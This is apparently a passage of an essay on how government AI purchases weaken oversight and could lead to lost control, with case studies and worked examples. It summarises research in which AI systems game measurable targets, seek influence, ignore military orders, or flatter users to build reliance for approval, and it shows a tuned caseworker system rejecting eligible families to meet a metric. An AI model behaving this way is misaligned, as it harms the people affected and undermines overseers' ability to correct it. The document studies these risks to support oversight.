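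## What oversight takes, and how purchases reduce it

The food-aid agency has to catch the AI caseworker's mistakes even if its supplier never withdraws. Suppose the system starts rejecting eligible applicants whose wages vary from month to month. Someone at the agency has to see that rejections have risen, judge that they are wrong, and intervene to stop them. Oversight capacity consists of these three abilities, and premise 4 is that purchases reduce it.

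The agency corrects an error only if all three steps succeed. If staff see a share *s* of the system's errors, recognise a share *j* of those, and can correct a share *i* of the ones they recognise, they correct *s* × *j* × *i* of the total. The table starts with an agency that manages 90 percent at each step and then makes three savings, each cutting a different share to 60 percent.

| | See | Judge | Intervene | Errors corrected |
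|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any saving | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Buys a licence with fewer logs | 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% |
| Also cuts technical staff | 60% | 60% | 90% | 32% |
| Also accepts the supplier's standard contract | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% |

The cuts are proportionally equal, but the first lowers the share of errors caught by 24 percentage points, the second by 16 and the third by 11. An agency loses little oversight by cancelling logs that nobody on its staff can read, so each saving makes the next one easier to defend. These figures are invented, and a real agency would struggle to find its own because it cannot count the errors that nobody saw.

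### Logs that cost extra

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. They had stolen a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove who a user is. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

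Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The State Department spotted something odd on 15 June, and the next day "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule its own security staff had written, set off several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. A week later Microsoft told the Commerce Department that Commerce was a victim too. Big Yellow Taxi analysed a log of mailbox access that only customers with the premium service could open. The State Department had access because it had bought G5, the premium licence whose security tools Microsoft had offered agencies free in 2021.

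An agency with the cheaper G3 licence could easily have defended its choice. G5 cost much more, and in most months the log would have recorded nothing of interest. Suppose the log costs an agency $100,000 a year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a break-in that only this log would reveal. If an early warning would save the agency $5 million, the log is worth $50,000 a year to it, half the price. But the State Department's alert led Microsoft to 21 other organisations. If the warning saved each of the 22 the same amount, the log would be worth $1.1 million a year to them together, but an agency that counts only its own benefit would still decline to buy it.

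The premium licence had limits too. Because of how the hackers got in, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Microsoft's logs normally went back 30 days, so the break-in may have begun earlier than the company first thought. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and no log that customers could buy would have shown it.

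The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic logs at no extra charge, and Microsoft had already agreed to give customers on standard licences access to more of them. Grotto (2025), in *How can DOGE fix federal IT?*, complains more broadly that suppliers charge the government extra for security features. An AI supplier could do the same with the records that explain a decision, such as which documents the model read and which version was running. If the food-aid agency bought a plan that deleted these records after 30 days, a family that appealed after 60 days would have no records to examine.

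### The Post Office and Horizon

A buyer can also lose the ability to see what a system is doing, even when the supplier records everything. Horizon, which contained no AI, is the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to British post office branches from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible for the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

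Fujitsu stored the full audit data, and the Post Office had to request extracts from it. The contract covered a set number of requests a year, and extra requests cost more. In many disputes the Post Office used simpler reports instead. In 2013 one of its analysts, Helen Rose, looked into a cancelled payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The reports made it look as if the subpostmaster had cancelled it, until a Fujitsu engineer explained that the system had done so automatically.

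In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

A cap on data requests is a normal way to keep a contract cheap, and it does little harm as long as the software works correctly. Prosecuting people without obtaining the data is much harder to defend, because a prosecutor has a duty to look for evidence of innocence. The Post Office had to pay to see what had happened in a branch because of the contract, but that does not excuse prosecuting without checking. Horizon is therefore partly a case of the ordinary bad conduct that premise 1 sets aside.

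### What the Air Force did not know about its own logistics

Records help only people who can interpret them. In 2004 the US Air Force turned to Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) for the Expeditionary Combat Support System, software to run its logistics. The system was supposed to replace more than 420 older ones and serve 250,000 users. Federal News Network reports that the Air Force cancelled it eight years later, after spending more than $1 billion and getting no usable capability.

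Mullins (2026), in *From Customer to Hostage*, treats this failure as typical of how the US government buys technology. She argues that since the 1970s and 1980s a belief in private markets has led the government to outsource work it needed to understand, and to buy large software systems as if they were pencils or office furniture. She cites an investigation by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which traced the failure mainly to buyers who knew too little about the product.

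The Pentagon's *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013) found that the Air Force never adequately worked out how its existing logistics processes ran or what it wanted to replace them with. It came to rely on its supplier's judgement, letting CSC take the lead in defining the requirements. CSC was therefore helping to write the standard for its own work, and the Air Force had no independent description to compare the results with.

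The fixed-price contract made this worse, though the Defense Department had a sound reason to require it. A fixed price normally protects the buyer because the supplier bears any overrun, but it suits a buyer that knows exactly what it wants. The Air Force changed the contract so often that it effectively paid all of CSC's costs, and under a fixed-price contract it had little right to see what those costs were.

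The Air Force also lost a measure that could have warned it. Earned value management compares the planned cost of the work a supplier has finished with its actual cost. If a task budgeted at $10 million is half done and has cost $8 million, it is $3 million over budget. On this programme the two figures were equal in every period, which would mean that nothing ever ran over or under budget. Staff concluded that the method did not work for a fixed-price contract and dropped it. After a restructuring in 2010, the programme collected better figures, and within a year they showed that it could not meet its targets.

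More expertise might not have saved the system. The Institute for Defense Analyses also thought it possible that "nobody in the world" knew how long the project would take or what it would cost. Measured by its number of connections to other systems, the project was 28 times larger than any comparable one. But experts might have advised against buying something so large. The Navy successfully introduced a similar system in the same years, after three pilot projects in which it learned how it wanted to work.

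Mullins also cites a 2007 McKinsey study, which found that the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outsourced IT than other banks did. Those banks may have performed well for other reasons, such as having the money to hire good engineers. Premise 4 holds only if buyers lose expertise, and the Air Force case shows a buyer that already lacked it when it signed the contract. Mullins's longer history provides evidence of that loss, because an agency that has outsourced its software for decades has had few chances to train people who understand it.

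### What suppliers tell their customers

A buyer without its own experts can ask the supplier to explain the product. One way is to use the GovAI Coalition's 23-question FactSheet, which more than 300 public bodies have used. But the coalition mainly checks whether suppliers have answered every question, and leaves each agency to judge the answers' accuracy and quality. Kuehnert and colleagues describe signs that agencies often struggle to do this. They also cite an earlier study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic facts about their algorithms, such as what training data the supplier had used.

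An agency can read a supplier's form with almost no effort, but testing a product takes staff and data. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the completed form to start a conversation, followed by tests or outside evaluation. An agency that stops at the form saves those resources but has judged only the supplier's description of the product.

Colleges are in a similar position when they buy early warning systems that predict which students may drop out, so that advisers know whom to contact. The supplier typically gives the college a score for each student but no access to the model that produces it. Ontario's colleges have good reason to buy these systems, since public money has fallen from 54 to 32 percent of their funding over a decade and they have few advisers to spare.

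In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what a college can do if the scores treat some groups of students unfairly. Using 168,550 student records from one Ontario college and a research model of their own, they tried six methods of adjusting the model's results without changing the model. The methods moved errors from one group to another but did not consistently reduce the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

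Suppose an adviser has time for forty students. The college lowers the threshold for international students, which adds ten of them to the adviser's list and displaces ten other students. If four of the ten added and four of the ten displaced need help, the adviser reaches no more struggling students than before. Yet the college's dashboard could now show international students and other students receiving equal attention. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre and stress that it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

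The study covers one college, and the researchers simulated the contract's restrictions instead of working with a supplier's live product. Even full access to the model would not let a college satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, because no method can do that when groups graduate at different rates. But a college with access could find out why the model scores a struggling student as safe. Without access, staff can adjust the scores until the dashboard looks right, but they cannot tell whether the changes have helped any students.

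### Assessors that suppliers pay

An agency can also rely on someone else's judgement. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which is part of GSA, vets cloud services once so that each agency need not repeat the whole review. It relies on private assessors to examine the products first. The cloud company hires and pays the assessors, which saves public money but gives them a reason to keep the company happy.

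ProPublica investigated the review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud for highly sensitive government data. Starting in 2020, FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it travels between servers. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers still did not have the detail they wanted. One reviewer said they had found a problem each time they managed to see inside the system.

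Microsoft hired two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, and both recommended the product. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed to assess it properly. Kratos denies this and stands by its work. Coalfire did not answer questions. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams.

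FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns in confidence, because it knew they might not put them in an official report. In another investigation, a former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos told ProPublica that the company's part in the process was like "leading the witness". GSA replies that payment creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet its standards. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so payment alone does not make an assessment worthless. The confidential channel is stronger evidence of a problem, because it would have been unnecessary if the reports were frank. Some AI companies now let independent assessors work inside the company, which raises the same question about who sets the terms.

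Agencies need such reviews more as they adopt AI tools, but FedRAMP has shrunk to roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA says the programme's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. ProPublica points out that agencies often lack the staff to do so, which leaves the government dependent on the suppliers' claims and on assessors the suppliers pay.

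### A refusal that became too expensive

The GCC High review also shows how an overseer can keep the formal power to intervene but find it harder to use. In late 2024 a new team of reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP could have refused to authorise the product, but approved it on 26 December, largely because a refusal would have disrupted agencies already using it.

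The Justice Department had deployed GCC High in early 2020, and the rules let agencies use a product while FedRAMP reviewed it. Other agencies took Justice's approval as a sign that the product was safe. Each could defend its choice, since a large department had checked the system and a federal review was under way. But every agency that joined made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse, until the reviewers thought they had little choice but to approve the product. They attached conditions and a warning about unknown risks to the approval, which left each agency to decide what to do about a product it already had.

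### What state contracts let a buyer do

An agency's power to intervene depends first on its contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77 percent of their provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent address transparency, 3.0 percent cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability.

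Boilerplate saves time for lawyers on both sides. In a separate set of more than 600 state AI contracts, the median value was about $1 million. If negotiating the right to test and suspend a system took $100,000 of legal and technical work, it would add a tenth to the cost of a contract of that size. A manager who expects the product to work could reasonably choose not to spend the money.

These percentages measure how much contract text deals with a subject, and they are weak evidence of how strong that text is. One enforceable right to suspend a system could protect the public better than ten vague promises of fairness. An average of 5.3 percent could mean either that nearly every contract has a transparency clause or that a few have many and the rest have none. The figures show that oversight takes up little space in these contracts, but a lawyer would have to read the clauses to find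 out what they allow an agency to do.

Some contracts also run for a decade or more. A state that signed a ten-year contract in 2018 agreed to its terms before suppliers were offering it chatbots, and the supplier can add AI when the state renews. States also share contracts that one of them has negotiated, so if a contract omits the right to suspend a system, many states can lack that right at once. Trade rules on source code do not prevent a buyer from asking for more, but a buyer that has already signed has little to bargain with.

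### When the supplier changes the model

Lauren Kahn's worry about replacing Claude is that people would keep checking for the old model's mistakes. The same worry applies to updates, which suppliers of language models release far more often than agencies sign contracts. An update can make a system more accurate overall and still let more mistakes reach the public, because people may not check for the new ones.

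Suppose the AI caseworker decides 1,000 applications a day and gets 50 wrong. Forty of those errors concern self-employed applicants, so human caseworkers have learned to recheck that group and catch nine in ten of its errors. The supplier then installs a model that makes only 40 errors a day, but most are in cases that the human caseworkers don't recheck.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
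| Errors a day | 50 | 40 |
| Among self-employed applicants | 40 | 10 |
| Errors that caseworkers catch | 36 | 9 |
| Errors that reach families | 14 | 31 |

The supplier can truthfully report that the model makes a fifth fewer errors, even though more than twice as many families receive a wrong decision. Caseworkers will eventually learn the new pattern of errors, but only if they know the model has changed and have enough time to study it before the next update.

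The contract can help here, but the notice of new AI features that OMB suggests is not enough. A model can start making different mistakes without gaining a new feature, so the clause should cover changes to the model itself. The right to go back to an earlier version is useful only while the supplier still runs that version. An agency could also refuse updates, but it would then miss improvements and perhaps security fixes. The food-aid agency would do better to keep a few thousand past cases with known answers and test every new version on them before using it. It would need staff who can decide what the right answers were.

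### A reviewer without time or skill

Many governments rely on a human reviewer to catch what testing misses. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and compares them with research on how people use automated advice. It concludes that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect. They tend to defer to the algorithm, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse.

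Green also thinks the requirement can do harm, because it lets an agency defend a faulty system by saying that a person makes the final decision, and it shifts the blame to a reviewer who had no say in how the system works. He wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both for public review before they start using the algorithm.

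Oversight takes time. Suppose the food-aid agency has two reviewers for 1,000 recommendations a day. In a seven-hour day, each has about 50 seconds per case, which is enough to do little more than press "approve". A trained reviewer of energy-bill applications needs at least five minutes for each one. At five minutes per case, the agency would need twelve reviewers to read all 1,000, and paying them would use up much of the saving that justified the purchase.

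The agency could make better use of the same two people by having them thoroughly read a random sample of 168 cases a day. In a week they would read 840 cases, enough to estimate a 5 percent error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. They would learn whether the system was getting worse, which they would not learn from 50-second checks. But sampling would not protect the other 832 families a day, whose cases nobody would have read, so the agency would still need a quick way to reopen those cases when the reviewers found a problem in the sample.

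Reviewers also need to understand what they are checking. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, supervised by US citizens with security clearances, whom it called digital escorts. According to the Online Journalism Awards' account of ProPublica's reporting, the escorts often lacked the expertise to understand what the far more skilled engineers were doing. Their presence satisfied a rule that a cleared American had to be watching, but many could not have recognised an attack. Microsoft defended the arrangement as tightly monitored, then announced that it would stop using China-based engineers for the department's work.

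### Skills that fade with use of AI

Even reviewers who start with the necessary skill may lose it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors then examined some patients with the tool and others without it. The study compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

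| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the tool | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the tool caused this, experienced doctors became noticeably worse at unaided work within months.

The study cannot establish what caused the fall, because it had no clinics that went without AI over the same period. The number of examinations rose by almost three quarters, so doctors may have had less time for each one. Skill loss alone also does not easily explain the last row of the table, where detection with the tool was lower than detection without it had been three months earlier. The tool should have made up for any lapse in attention, so different patients or busier clinics may account for part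 of the drop.

The food-aid agency could run a stronger test by randomly choosing half its caseworkers to keep deciding some applications by hand, then having all its caseworkers decide the same set of past cases after a year. Caseworkers might lose more skill than the doctors did, since the doctors still performed many examinations without AI. They might lose less, because reading wage records is very different from spotting a growth on a moving image. Agencies that stop replacing retired caseworkers will lose skill however AI affects the people who stay.

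### Purchases that add oversight

AI systems can also make a government easier to inspect. An AI caseworker can log every document it read and every rule it applied, while a human caseworker may leave no record of why an application failed. An agency can also run the same application through the system twice, changing only the applicant's surname, to see whether the answer changes. It can't do this with a human caseworker, who would remember the first version. Software can also monitor thousands of decisions at once. "Big Yellow Taxi" was automated monitoring of this kind, and it checked a supplier using a log that the State Department had bought from that supplier.

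Some governments also publish records of their AI systems. In November 2025 Canada released a register of 409 systems in 42 federal departments and agencies, including who developed each one and what data it uses. A similar register in New Orleans could have told council members about the Palantir software years earlier. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that the Canadian entries largely leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they need, and how they deal with uncertain results. Without those details, readers may be unable to judge whether anyone is checking a system properly.

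Better records could outweigh the losses elsewhere. Suppose that before the purchase the food-aid agency saw 50 percent of wrong decisions, recognised 80 percent of those as wrong, and could correct 80 percent of the ones it recognised. It therefore corrected 32 percent overall. The new system's logs let it see 95 percent of wrong decisions. If the agency keeps its skilled staff, it now corrects 61 percent. If staff leave and the agency recognises only 30 percent of the errors in the logs, it corrects 23 percent, which is less than before the purchase.

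The result depends partly on who can use the records. Subpostmasters had been able to check their paper accounts themselves. The Horizon system that replaced those accounts recorded more, but only Fujitsu held the full electronic record. The result also depends on whether the agency keeps people who can read the logs and act on them. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that governments need more technologists on staff as they outsource more, because these people shape contracts and propose alternatives when something breaks.

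Such staff are cheap compared with what AI saves. The food-aid agency cut its caseworkers from 60 to 20, which saves $3.2 million a year at $80,000 a post. Employing five people at the same pay to test the system and decide cases by hand would cost $400,000 a year, an eighth of the saving. But the agency's director would have to explain why an automated office needs five more people than its neighbour.

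Some of the losses in oversight also had causes other than purchases. FedRAMP shrank because the Trump administration cut its staff and budget, which it could have done without buying any AI. An agency can also buy an AI caseworker and keep all its auditors, so Premise 4 does not hold for every purchase. It is most convincing when an agency recovers the cost of a purchase by cutting the staff who did the work, because in an office like the food-aid agency they are also the people who could tell when the system was wrong.

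## From weaker oversight to lost control over AI systems

An agency that corrects only 22 percent of its system's errors has poor oversight, but it may still be in control. Officials in Arkansas could have switched off the home-care algorithm even though none of them could explain it. Premise 5 is that weaker oversight becomes lost control once systems act on their own.

An agency can usually still switch off its AI system, but doing so can become very harmful. Suppose the food-aid agency receives 1,000 applications a day, and a delay harms a family as much as a wrong rejection. If caseworkers can decide 950 applications a day by hand, switching off the AI caseworker delays 50 families a day, so the director should switch it off once it wrongly rejects more than 50 a day. If they can decide only 250, switching it off delays 750 families a day, so a director who wants to limit the harm leaves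 it running until it wrongly rejects more than 750 a day. The off switch works in both cases, but the second director has to accept fifteen times as much harm before using it.

An organization with an old payroll system that nobody dares to replace is in a similar position. But payroll software does much the same thing every month, so the organization at least knows which flaws it is tolerating.

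### What separates lost control from ordinary IT trouble

Five more conditions would turn trouble like the payroll case into lost control over AI. Governments meet some of these conditions much more fully than others.

| Condition | In government in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The system acts and does not only advise | In some routine work |
| It does more than people can check | Probably common where agencies buy AI to save labour |
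| The agency buys the checking from AI suppliers too | Little public evidence |
| The staff who could take over have gone | In some outsourced IT, but seldom because of AI |
| Rivals that drop their checks gain | Strongly in defence, weakly in benefits |

Governments buy AI systems that advise, such as Anthropic's assistant for caseworkers, and systems that act, such as Promise's agent. Reviewers still check the agent's results, though. At the Pentagon, Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent.

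Agencies buy AI systems to save labour, which can leave reviewers with more cases than they can check carefully. If a careful check takes about as long as the work itself, an agency saves labour only on the cases it doesn't check carefully. How far this has gone in a particular office depends on how long its reviewers spend on each case, which contract records don't show.

One remedy is to buy a second AI system to check the first. Suppose the AI caseworker makes 50 errors a day, and the checker catches 80 percent of the errors it would not have made itself. If the two systems never make the same mistakes, 10 errors a day get through. If the checker would have made half of the 50 errors too, it passes those 25 and misses 5 of the other 25, so 30 get through. The agency sees a report of 20 errors caught and may well be satisfied with the checker. The evidence that models share errors makes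 this a real danger, but people still do the paid checking that governments are known to rely on, such as FedRAMP assessments.

Governments have the fewest staff who could take over the work where they outsourced it long before AI, as the Air Force had before it tried to replace its logistics software. Most of today's AI systems are too new for an office to have lost all the staff who could do the work without them. When the Pentagon removed Claude, some of its staff went back to searching data by hand, which was slow but possible.

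Competition affects public bodies less directly than companies. A state that takes a long time to check every food-aid case does not lose residents to its neighbours, though it may miss a federal target and pay a penalty. Armed forces face much stronger pressure, because a commander who waits for a human check could lose to one who does not. Defence, the part of government where this pressure is strongest, also accounts for nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts.

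Removing one condition can be enough to keep control. If the food-aid agency keeps enough caseworkers to decide 950 applications a day, its director can stop the system with little disruption, even if the agency acts alone and every neighbouring state has dropped its checks. Someone still has to notice that the system is going wrong, but checking a sample of cases can be enough.

### Systems that pursue what officials can measure

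Most writing on how people might gradually lose control concerns whole societies. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe as a powerful system surprising its makers and quickly overpowering everyone.

Christiano's first scenario starts from the difference between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. Police can learn by trial and error how to reduce reported crime. Learning how to prevent crime this way is harder, because reports can also fall when victims stop reporting. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and he expects machine learning to increase this imbalance, since it can try a vast number of strategies and keep those that improve the measured result.

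A version of this could happen in the food-aid agency without any great advance in AI. Suppose the state pays a penalty if more than 6 percent of its payments are for the wrong amount. When the agency wrongly rejects a family, it makes no payment, so the error does not count toward the limit. The agency tunes its AI caseworker by trial and error until the state is within the limit.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
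|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 | 650 |
| Approved for the wrong amount | 80 | 30 |
| Payment error rate | 10% | 4.6% |
| Eligible families rejected | 10 | 160 |

The tuned system rejects applicants with irregular wages, because their payments are the hardest to get right. Nobody asked for this, but it removes the penalty. If officials notice, they might add a second target of reducing successful appeals. Further tuning could then favour rejection letters that fewer people understand well enough to appeal.

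Christiano thinks people will keep up for a while by spotting such tricks and improving their measures. He expects that improving the measures will eventually become too complicated for people, who will hand the job to systems that also learned by trial and error. The many systems pursuing the old targets would then resist large attempts at reform. He doesn't think there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a time.

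Christiano's story starts from familiar experience, since human managers also learn to meet a target without serving its purpose. It ends with a forecast that people will no longer be able to steer society. He supports this forecast with an argument about how the two kinds of reasoning will compete, but offers no data on when human correction would fail.

Christiano's second scenario adds systems that seek influence. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to be given more of it. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. If it did, they might behave usefully until a shock such as a war or cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail together. Control could also disappear without any visible disaster. A military leader might give an order, find that the automated forces ignore it,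 and then discover that the response to this failure depends on the same systems.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers and then struggling to take it back, because nearly all the workers would be AIs that opposed the change. This scenario is much more extreme than an agency having too few caseworkers, since it assumes AI systems with preferences of their own and the power to act on them.

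Christiano did not think such outcomes were the most likely. In the comments on his post, he wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want, well enough to avoid catastrophe. The researcher Carl Shulman objected there that a long period of partly lost control would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and repair most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly all control over the future. If Shulman is right, the slow decline in the food-aid example would not last decades. The agency would either get much better tools for checking its systems or face a problem far larger than procurement.

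### Losing influence while every system obeys

Christiano's scenarios depend on systems that pursue something other than what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
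2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company with more economic power can use it to change policy, which can bring it still more economic power.
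6. If enough of them drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim matters most for government. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can withhold their money or refuse an order. If a governor secretly told the food-aid agency to reject applicants from districts that voted for an opponent, some of the agency's 60 caseworkers would probably refuse or tell a journalist. An AI caseworker that did exactly what its operator wanted would reject the applicants.

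In that case, the public has lost control over the governor even though the governor fully controls the AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore covers more than premise 5, which concerns control over the systems themselves. Making AI more obedient would help with premise 5 but could also make the governor's abuse easier.

The historical support for the second claim comes largely from states funded by oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states depend less on their citizens, who then take less part in politics. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might develop similarly. This is an analogy, since no such state exists yet, and oil states differ from other states in many ways besides their source of income.

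Automation can also weaken human skills before it arrives, because employers and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose it costs the food-aid agency $30,000 to train a caseworker to decide difficult cases by hand, and the training is worth $10,000 a year. If the caseworker will use the skill for ten years, the agency gains $70,000. But if the director expects an AI system to take over in two years, the agency can expect to lose $10,000, so it stops offering the training.

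Two years later, the agency has few people who can decide difficult cases, and it has to buy the system whether or not the product is any good. The director's forecast was partly self-fulfilling. The agency loses skill because nobody teaches it, which can happen years before staff lose it by relying on AI. An expectation is enough to cause this, so it could already be happening in 2026, but Kulveit and colleagues describe it as an incentive and do not measure it.

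### Small steps and a final shock

Many small losses can also lead to a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the "decisive" route, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over, causes the catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society relies on, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

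Twenty states that share one AI caseworker could go partway down the second route. Suppose the product fails for ten working days. In the first year, each state's caseworkers can still decide 950 of 1,000 daily applications by hand, so 500 applications are waiting when the failure ends. Ten years later they can decide only 250 a day, so the same failure leaves 7,500 waiting in each state, or 150,000 in all, and no state has caseworkers to lend to its neighbours.

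A delay in food aid, even in twenty states, is very far from the collapse of civilisation. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires similar weakness in many connected systems, including markets and democratic institutions, and purchasing can cause only part of that weakness. She also leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. Without them, her account explains how losses could combine, but a government cannot use it to judge how close it is to danger.

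Gradual loss of control also gets less testing than sudden loss. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the two as separate risks and includes only sudden loss among the risks that leading AI companies typically assess. Those assessments measure what a model can do, but the food-aid agency's control over its system also depends on how many caseworkers it has left, which testing the model can't show.

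*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes closest to the argument about procurement. It describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", which they justify by the time or money saved. In this account, AI first handles emails and administrative tasks, then supervises departments and supply chains. More AI is then needed to keep pace with the AI already in use. People lose the skills to take over, and shutting the systems down would cut off their livelihoods. Militaries cannot withdraw either, because a force without AI would be outmatched.

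The passage takes up less than a page of a long paper on national security, and it describes the process without examining any organisation that has gone through it. The rest of the paper shows how strong the pressure is. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about governments becoming dependent on automated defence, but they call AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential. They want people to keep meaningful control over these systems, but a government that followed this advice would have to keep bearing the burden of that control while its rivals might not.

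### An adviser whose user stops checking

One tradition in AI safety is to "box" a system by letting it answer questions but not act, so that nothing happens unless a person chooses to follow its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how such a system could still gain power as its user stops second-guessing it.

In each round of the model, the user follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done without it. Reliance on the advice changes from one round to the next:

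next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how much the latest message builds it. η is zero for a plain, helpful answer and positive for a flattering one that encourages the user to come back.

The designers reward the system for the user's approval. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it earns 0.1 less approval now. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, and because a more reliant user questions the answers less, every later answer earns 0.01 more. Reliance does not fade in this example, and approval one round later counts for 5 percent less. In a conversation of *n* rounds, one such message at the start brings in an extra

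0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

Over 15 rounds, the gain from building reliance adds up to 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 the system loses by building it. Over 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102. The system that earns the most approval therefore never builds reliance in conversations of 15 rounds but starts to in conversations of 16, so a deployment can go from safe to unsafe solely because the system remembers the user for one more round.

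If the system's memory is never wiped, Oberman's formulas imply that it does best to build reliance for 64 rounds and then stop, at which point the user follows its advice about 47 percent of the time. If future approval counts for only 1 percent less per round, it does best to stop when the user follows its advice about 90 percent of the time.

A safety check at launch would miss this because the user starts out independent, and no message can change their behaviour in a single round by more than their current reliance allows. Oberman shows that a cap on ε works better if the conversation cannot change it, because it limits how much effect the user's own choices can lose. Wiping the system's memory often enough removes the reason to build reliance. Neither measure recovers what the user has already lost by following bad advice.

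In a benefits office, ε would be the share of recommendations that reviewers approve without forming their own view. A high approval rate doesn't show that ε is high, because reviewers should approve good recommendations. The agency could measure ε by mixing in 100 recommendations it knows are wrong. If reviewers approve 80 of them, a system that officially only advises is making most of the decisions. The agency could keep ε at or below 0.8 by having reviewers decide one case in five before they see any advice.

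Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature. It describes one user and one adviser, and it leaves out the loss of the user's own skill and any change in what the user wants. His proof concerns an ideal system that maximises approval over time, so it does not show that any product on sale behaves this way. He points to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users and agree with them, as a visible effect of the same incentive.

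### Control may pass to the supplier

When an agency can't correct its AI system, the supplier often can, by retraining the model, installing an older version or shutting the service down. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was worth having only because Anthropic could shape what Claude did. One objection is therefore that "lost control over AI" is a misleading name for a transfer of control from officials to a company, which is made up of people who are subject to laws and courts.

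This describes the documented cases well. Fujitsu could see and change Post Office accounts that subpostmasters could not check for themselves. Such a transfer is bad for the public, but it is a problem of dependence and does not require premise 5. The stronger conclusion holds only if the supplier also loses control.

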